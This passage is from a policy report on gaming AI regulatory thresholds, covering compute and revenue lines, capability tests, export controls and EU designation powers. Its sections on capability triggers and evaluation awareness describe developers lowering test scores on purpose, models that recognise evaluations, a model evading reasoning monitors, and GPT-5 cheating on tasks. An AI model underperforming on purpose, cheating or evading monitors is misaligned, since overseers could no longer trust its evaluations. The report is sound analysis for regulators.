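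A laboratory might also get computing from a cloud company in return for a share of future profits, and argue that it has paid nothing. Election law counts the value of free services to a candidate as an in-kind contribution, but the bill has no equivalent rule.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards that are hard to game and do not discourage developers from reducing risks. These two aims can conflict. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just above $1 billion could fall below the threshold by cutting its safety tests. The European Commission excludes safety testing from its compute totals, which gives developers a reason to relabel other work as tests. For a spending threshold as high as $1 billion, the bill's approach seems better because few companies would drop useful tests to avoid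 paying for an audit, while relabeling costs them almost nothing.

### What firms do near a size line

Economists have measured how firms respond to size cutoffs in other areas of law. They look for bunching, which means more firms just below the cutoff, and fewer just above it, than a smooth distribution of sizes would produce.

In France, many labor rules begin at 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, more than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50. The economists compared actual firm sizes with their estimate of firm sizes without the rules, and inferred that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

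Part of the response may have been evasion. In a 2022 policy brief for the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared the headcounts that firms reported with payroll records. The bunching at 49 employees was much weaker in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms under-reported their staff.

The American example concerns public float, the market value of a company's shares held by outside investors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required public companies to have an auditor check their financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this rule for companies with a float below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

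Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies below the exemption threshold with a control group. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a share price. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found companies bunching below several public float thresholds. From the amount of bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value.

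The float test is unusually easy to manage because companies measure their float on one day a year, so a company needs a low share price, or fewer shares in outsiders' hands, only on that day. But under rules the Commission adopted in 2005, a company that had crossed $75 million could leave the regulated category only once its float fell below $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month total has a similar effect because no single day's figure can change it much.

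These studies do not show that AI developers will stay small. A French firm that stops at 49 employees gives up one worker, but a developer that could earn $1.5 billion and holds its revenue to $499 million gives up about $1 billion, mainly to avoid writing a framework and reporting to a state. Rearranging subsidiaries, invoices or cost categories is far cheaper, so drafters should expect avoidance of that kind. There are also too few developers for bunching to show up in statistics, so regulators would have to look at each company near a line.

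The exception is a laboratory that relies on investors' money. Under the July bill, it can earn almost $1.4 million a month and stay out of the large tier, however much it spends. It would lose very little by turning away a few customers to stay under that limit.

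## Would a trigger based on capability be harder to game?

A capability trigger would prevent most of the avoidance that works against compute and revenue lines, because dividing a training run or delaying an invoice does not change what a model can do. It would apply to a laboratory that turns away customers to stay under a revenue cutoff. It would also cover Company A's small distilled model if that model could help somebody make a weapon, however little compute went into it.

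A trigger based on capability would also be easier to get wrong. A regulator can add up chip-hours from billing records, but someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, and the developer usually controls the model, the choice of tests and the timing. Lawmakers could write a test score into the statute, let each developer set its own thresholds, or rely on a finding by an official or an outside assessor.

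### A test score fixed in law

Suppose a statute covered any model that scores at least 60 percent on an official 500-question biology exam. The score would depend on how the tester runs the exam as well as on the model, so this trigger would be less precise than a threshold of 10^26 operations, even if it looks just as exact. A model that gets 55 percent when it answers at once might get 70 percent with a search tool and more time to reason. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability, and a developer that wants a low score can do very little of it.

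A developer could also get below the threshold by luck. Suppose a model would average 61 percent over many versions of the exam. With 500 questions, its score would typically vary by about 2.2 points between versions, so it would fall below 60 percent about 31 percent of the time. A developer that could try three fresh versions and report the lowest score would have a 67 percent chance of escaping the law. The statute could prevent this by requiring developers to report every run and counting the highest score.

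Companies normally want high scores and advertise them. A legal cutoff would reward a low score in one subject. A developer could train its model to do badly on that style of question while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. It could also remove dangerous biology from the training data, which would lower the score by reducing what the model knows, as the legislature would want.

A fixed exam also becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own assessment. A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer measures improvement. If every new model passes the exam in the statute, the law covers them all and the score no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

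### Thresholds that developers write themselves

California's law requires each large frontier developer to define the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, publish them in its frontier AI framework, and follow that framework. This makes sense because developers know more than legislators about which tests work. But a developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and it can reduce that risk by promising less.

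xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices in brief and general terms, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide the detail that its competitors do.

A developer can also reword a threshold when a model gets close to it. California allows this if the developer publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. New versions of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. New wording may be clearer or stricter, so frequent revision doesn't prove gaming. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons so that readers can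 check. A law could also apply the old threshold to any model already in training.

Developers can also miss problems. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result.

### Findings by officials and outside assessors

An outside assessor has less reason to want a low result, unless the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Illinois will require annual audits, but developers will hire the auditors. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed for a state law, but he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because the statute requires only "demonstrated competence" and accepted practice, and gives no agency express power to add detail.

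Independent testers are of limited use without adequate access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also did not have to act on the institute's advice.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would make testing by CAISI, the federal AI testing body, mandatory before a model's release. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, CAISI could not block a release under this blueprint, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer might gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited for answers. Eight days after the blueprint was published, Anthropic proposed a stronger system,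 in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

The developer may also control what an assessor can publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report about models acting against their developer's wishes. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. But under such terms, readers who see a favorable review cannot tell whether the developer has suppressed unfavorable ones.

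Even a thorough test can come too late, or never, if the law requires it only before release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, and did not plan to release it. Such a law would not require anyone to test that model, even if staff used it every day.

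### Models that recognize tests

For several years before 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. An AI model may do something similar without anyone planning it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves differently during tests may look safer, or less capable, than it is.

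One way to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose is to read the reasoning it writes out while it works. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, using another AI system to do the reading, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same check caught the model cheating on many tasks. But METR's confidence in its results also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

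This check is getting less reliable. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

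Compute thresholds do not have this problem, because a model's behavior cannot change the number of operations used to train it. Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, and prosecutors could charge them for it. If a model learns on its own to recognize tests, its developer can report a misleadingly low score in good faith. A law could require developers to report signs of evaluation awareness along with the score, and could treat the score as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

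### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in autumn 2026 the company and METR disagreed in public over how close Anthropic had come to it. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the company can reach it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. Three further conditions apply to the doubling:

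- The company must "observe or expect" it.
- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a capability index rises 30 points in a year, after averaging 15 points a year and never rising more than 18. Progress is twice as fast as the earlier average but only 1.67 times as fast as the best earlier year. Anthropic's policy requires comparing current progress with both the fastest sustained progress the company had seen before AI contributed much and the progress it would now expect without AI's help.

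The choice of what to measure matters even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, people's work has to speed up by roughly the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. A threshold of "AI doubles researchers' productivity" would therefore have been met much earlier than the similar-sounding "AI doubles progress".

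The table shows how the public position changed over three months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Had progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | No, it had sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Best estimate just under 2, plausibly above it |
| November 2 | Anthropic's filing to investors | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
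| November 5 | METR's review | The models of July 15 had plausibly crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met it, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's next filing | Yes, judging by expected progress |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but objected that the public report understated the acceleration. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

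Anthropic has a reasonable defense. Its public wording was literally true, and the private report said its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations also leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. But the private report said they plausibly had, and the public version did not reveal this. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, more severely. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence of the overall risk.

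METR also studied Anthropic more broadly between August and October. A small team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of treating the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger.

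Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress should demand the full report. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes from the public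 version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This does not contradict the previous day's system card, which concerned a single model. Counting expected progress is sensible, because a company that waits for benchmark results learns about a change only after the research behind it is finished. California's compute rule also counts plans, since it covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute. But an inspector can check a planned training run against orders and budgets, whereas Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

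None of this looks like gaming, since Anthropic declared the threshold met before its own data clearly showed a doubling. It also had little reason to avoid declaring it. Meeting the threshold mainly triggers plans that Anthropic wrote itself, such as recording critical AI development work and doing more security research. If a law had required the company to stop training at a factor of two, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have been worth billions of dollars, and the public could not have checked most of the evidence. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company disclosed it in a share prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal liability.

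### Catastrophic, severe, out of control

A capability trigger has to describe the harm it is meant to prevent, and some of the words used are vague. The state laws define "catastrophic risk" with clear numbers for deaths and property damage, but they also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the model to "materially contribute". Suppose a model raises a trained team's chance of making a biological weapon from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. One assessor could call the increase material because the risk rose by a fifth, while another could call it immaterial because the risk rose by only 0.2 percentage points, and both would be using the word correctly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which applies to an "imminent catastrophic risk", also requires a judgement about timing.

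"Loss of control" is even harder to define. California requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but its list of definitions does not include the phrase. It could mean that a model copied itself to an outside server, or only that an agent kept working after its user told it to stop. The California rule is workable because it requires death or injury, and people can usually agree on whether somebody was hurt. A duty to test models for loss of control before release could not rely on that criterion, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control.

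The institute makes a similar criticism of "severe risk" in OpenAI's blueprint, a company proposal rather than a bill. The blueprint uses the term for testing, whistleblower protection and liability without defining it. A definition left for later can take a long time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of the incidents companies must report was still unsettled.

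Vague wording can also make the reach of federal law unclear. The June draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, and Bullock says no existing federal law overriding state law uses this phrase, so courts would have no precedent to guide them. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that development is hard to separate from deployment, since companies keep adjusting their models after release.

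In campaign finance, vague rules favored speakers with good lawyers and led others to give up lawful speech. Under the AI laws, a confident developer can publish a thin framework and argue later about what counts as "material", while a more cautious one might withhold a model it could lawfully release.

### Withdrawing a model from everyone

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, because of concern about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic then cut off all users, including Americans, which may have gone further than the order required.

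The accounts differ on why. American Action Forum, a policy institute, says Anthropic did it to avoid the risk of noncompliance. That would be overcompliance, in which a company gives up lawful activity to be safe. Bullock says the order amounted in practice to a demand to withdraw the model from the public entirely, in which case Anthropic did only what it had to. Both accounts are commentaries, not official records, so we cannot tell from them whether the company had a narrower option.

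Bullock's reading fits the practical problem Anthropic faced. A chatbot company can usually see which country a user connects from, but an order about foreign nationals also covers a French citizen in Chicago. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check citizenship, which its ordinary accounts did not require. On this view, the order is a weak example of harm from vague wording, because it was clear about who was barred but the company had no quick way to identify them.

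It better illustrates what can happen when officials act on a model's capabilities without a law written for the purpose. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but he objects that the government was caught by surprise, relied on powers of doubtful legality and gave the company no due process. A developer could not have looked up in advance which capability would lead to such an order or how to get it lifted.

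### Do unclear duties deter open release?

Critics of AI bills often argue that uncertain duties will stop developers from publishing models for others to download. In 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that California's SB 1047 would harm open-source development and academic research. One objection was that the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, and they cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Legislators limited that duty to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could observe its effects.

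The evidence from Europe is firmer, because a developer withheld an open model there and named legal uncertainty as the reason. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-processing Llama models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its license for those models later excluded companies and people based there. But the dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data under privacy law, not about frontier safety rules, and Meta was lobbying for changes at the time.

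The claim about smaller firms is mostly a prediction. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the tests and audits in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup would reach just as it became a frontier developer. How many startups the tests and audits would deter depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and the blueprint doesn't specify either.

A developer's internal record showing that it planned a release, received legal advice about an unclear duty and then cancelled would be evidence that unclear duties deter releases. The *Jennings* case, over a busing ad that the New York Times first refused and later printed, provided something close to that for political ads. A count of unreleased models would be weaker evidence, because companies hold models back for many reasons, including cost, safety and secrecy.

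## Who can redraw the line or reach past it?

US export controls on AI chips are the clearest case in AI policy of a company designing a product around a numerical limit. The chipmaker Nvidia twice prepared chips for China that fell just under the legal limits, and each time the US government changed the rules to stop it. Nvidia's new chips became public within about a month of each set of limits, while the government took 11 months to respond the first time and 17 months the second. Even so, export officials can act much faster than most officials who will apply the AI safety laws.

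### One chip, two limits

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The company had expected about $400 million in sales there that quarter, according to Fortune (2023). A general rule followed on October 7. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explained that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

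The rule covered a chip only if it passed two limits at once. One was a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more, as listed in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The other was a processing score of 4,800 or more. To get the score, an engineer multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

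312 × 16 = 4,992

Its transfer rate was exactly 600, so the limits fitted the A100 closely.

The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under just one. By November 8 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had a transfer rate of 400 and the same processing score as the A100. According to Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Nvidia moved quickly partly because it had learned roughly where the limits would be from the August letter. In March 2023 it also cut the H100's transfer rate from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800.

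Slower links make it harder to train a large model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. But good engineers can use software to make up for much of the lost speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

### Total performance, density and the H20

The government announced new limits on October 17, 2023. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that they had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. They dropped the transfer rate and based the limits on the processing score, now called total processing performance, and on performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

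| Total processing performance | Performance density | What a seller of data-center chips to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a license, which officials would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a license, which officials would normally refuse |
| 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 | Notify the government and wait up to 25 days |
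| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 | Notify the government and wait up to 25 days |

The density test stops a company from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Suppose a designer divides a chip with a score of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three. Each piece scores 1,600 on about 267 square millimeters. The density is still 6, so each piece needs a license. If the designer divides the chip into four, each piece scores 1,200 and is exempt, but the buyer has to connect four times as many chips.

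The bureau also made the rule easier to apply. Companies had complained that firms could calculate the old processing score in more than one way, and that a clause covering "any other item" with similar performance would lead cautious firms to give up lawful exports. The bureau wrote a clearer formula and replaced the clause with a list of nine product categories.

About three weeks after the announcement, news reports described a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 cutoff, and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 cutoff, so a seller did not even have to notify the government. The table compares it with the earlier chips.

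| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Exempt | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Exempt | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Exempt | Exempt |

Nvidia had reduced the H20's processing score to about 15 percent of the H100's. But it restored the full transfer rate, which the rule no longer counted, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. No rule had counted memory speed, which matters most when a model is answering questions. As developers began to let models reason for longer before replying, answering questions became a larger part of AI computing, and the H20 became more valuable without any change to the chip.

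In December 2023, Nvidia similarly released a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a score near 4,700, down from about 5,285. The rule exempted chips below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers.

Nvidia rejects the charge that its products follow the letter of the rules but not their spirit, and its position is reasonable. The government had published limits, Nvidia obeyed them, and Chinese buyers got weaker chips than they would otherwise have had. Both redesigns were avoidance, not evasion. Whether they were also gaming depends on whether officials set the limits at the performance they could accept or only to identify the A100 and H100. The bureau's 2023 comments suggest that, at least for the A800 and H800, officials had wanted to stop more than the limits covered.

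### Letters to individual companies

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day. The government took another 16 months to control the H20. On April 9, 2025, under a new president, it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell the chip to China.

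It did so by letter, without changing the general limits. Export law lets the bureau tell a company that a particular product needs a license, and the requirement can take effect immediately. The government had used a letter in August 2022, and again in October 2023, when it told Nvidia that the strictest of the new limits would apply at once instead of in November. The April 2025 letter covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed or transfer rate, so Nvidia could not avoid the license requirement by lowering the processing score again.

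A letter works well against a company that has designed around a rule, because it names the product. It is less fair and less predictable than a rule, since the public may learn of it only when the company tells investors, and a competitor with a similar chip may need a separate letter. It can also be expensive for a company that relied on the published limits. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, and $2.5 billion of sales it could not ship that quarter. Export-related inventory charges contributed to a fall in its gross margin for the year from 75.0 to 71.1 percent, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia deserves less sympathy because Raimondo had warned it, but it couldn't tell from one administration's warning what the next would do.

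Officials who can tighten a limit quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would license H20 sales after all. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, since January 15, 2026, it has considered exports of the much stronger H200 case by case instead of with a presumption of denial. Exporters have to show that there are enough chips for US customers and have the chips tested in the United States. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog, an unsigned site. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sales the government had stopped nine months before the new policy.

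### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company could also leave the chips in another country and use them over the internet. In October 2023, the bureau cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It dealt with the subsidiaries by requiring a license to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but it only asked cloud companies for their views on renting access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that the license requirement still applied.

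A rule on renting took effect on November 19, 2026, more than three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing controls through data centers in third countries.

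"Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 per chip. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the speed used in earlier calculations, they would need a little over a year to train a model with 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one with 10^26. A customer who stayed under the line at one site therefore could not train a frontier model there in any useful time, but could still run models or train small ones.

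The rule anticipates several ways around that number:

- **Several sites.** Data centers that share work and data over a network count as one.
- **A later change of customer.** An operator that already has the chips needs a license before it starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company.
- **Foreign-made servers.** A US-controlled chip counts even when it is a small part of a foreign product.
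- **Stockpiling.** The rule took effect on the day of publication. Operators already providing such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

A customer could still avoid the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training one model but adequate for running many copies of it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as ones that suggest products in online shops, so somebody has to check what customers use the chips for.

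### Who may move an AI threshold?

The bureau could respond to Nvidia without asking Congress because export law lets it set technical limits by regulation and put them into effect before the public comments. The officials responsible for the AI laws have less freedom.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | A delegated act, which Parliament or the member states' governments can block |
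| California SB 53 | The legislature | Up or down | A new statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | A regulation, after public comment and with at least 180 days' delay |

A delegated act is a Commission regulation that amends technical details of an EU law. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can therefore respond to avoidance faster than a new law could be passed, but more slowly than the Commerce Department can by letter.

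An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a similar power, which would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before that year's final deadline for passing bills, lists the removal among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, along with the increase in the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million.

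Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders could verify it, criteria that will tend to favor another bright line. The recommendations aren't binding, and even if the legislature acts on the first report in its 2027 session, a new threshold normally wouldn't take effect until January 1, 2028. By then a developer could have planned, trained and released several models below the old threshold.

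### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, which fits poorly with its criteria for setting them. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to choose the thresholds that best separate developers whose work presents catastrophic risk from those whose work doesn't, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms let a developer build the same model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If they halved the compute needed each year, a capability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 3 × 10^25 after two years, when the Under Secretary's first review is due. The Under Secretary could then find that the threshold was missing dangerous models, but raising it would only miss more of them.

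There are several good arguments for the restriction. A company below the threshold can invest without worrying that an official will bring it under a law with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress, which answers to voters, would decide whether to regulate more companies. An administration could not lower the threshold to punish a developer it disliked, a real concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. And because computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year, so the most common correction may well be to raise it.

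That last argument is weaker than it looks. Cheaper computing pushes more models above the line but does nothing about the capable models that remain below it. The bill's spending tests would also protect small companies from the heavier duties if the compute threshold fell.

The restriction also helps developers who stay just below the threshold. If several stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in response. Regulated companies would have good reason to press for increases, and a mistaken increase might be hard to undo. Agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, so the Under Secretary could probably return to 10^26 after raising the threshold to 10^27. But a company could challenge the reversal, since the bill mentions only increases.

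Congress could keep much of the protection without banning reductions. For example, it could let the Under Secretary lower a threshold by no more than half in any two-year period, with a year's notice and only for models whose training had not yet begun. It is not yet clear whether Trahan's November revision of the bill keeps the one-way power, or what updating powers the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would give.

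### The EU's power to designate a model

Changing a threshold affects every developer. A backstop is a discretionary power to cover a case that a bright line misses, so officials can use it on a single model without changing the threshold. The EU has the broadest backstop in current AI law. It works alongside the bright line instead of replacing it, unlike the fallback definition that Congress wrote for campaign ads in 2002.

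The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it must supply evidence that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects that evidence, the heavier duties apply.

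For a model below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
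- its results on tests, including its autonomy and ability to learn new tasks
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered individual users

For example, the Commission could designate DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training fell about 3 percent short of the line, if the model's size, training data and test results showed abilities equivalent to those of the leading models. It would not have to settle whether later training stages pushed the total over the line.

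This makes stopping just short of 10^25 much less useful as a way to avoid regulation. It also leaves developers in that range less certain, since the Act does not say how much weight each factor has. The IRS's list of factors for political ads had the same fault, and speakers had to guess first and learn the answer later. Under the Act, a designated developer at least gets a decision addressed to it, which it can challenge in the EU's courts or, after six months, ask the Commission to reconsider.

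A designation takes staff, evidence and a willingness to argue with a powerful company. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is little record of how readily it will use its power to designate models. If it never designates any, developers may come to treat 10^25 as a firm boundary.

### Emergency orders

No US state has an equivalent of designation. The nearest federal equivalent would be the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue only against a model above 10^26. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by modifying the named one, and to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, even if those models were below 10^26.

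Suppose the Secretary suspends the large model of Company A, the invented developer in the earlier examples. If the company then trains a small model on the large one's text output, this clause would extend the order to the small model, even at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which New York's repealed distillation clause did not do. But this clause would not apply if the company made the small model before it received the order, so a developer that expected trouble would have reason to distill early.

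The order would bind the developer's affiliates. It would also apply to anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them, which the bill's size tests do not. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if willful.

The bill limits this power mainly through procedure:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
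2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence.
3. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asked for a hearing, the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that comes sooner.
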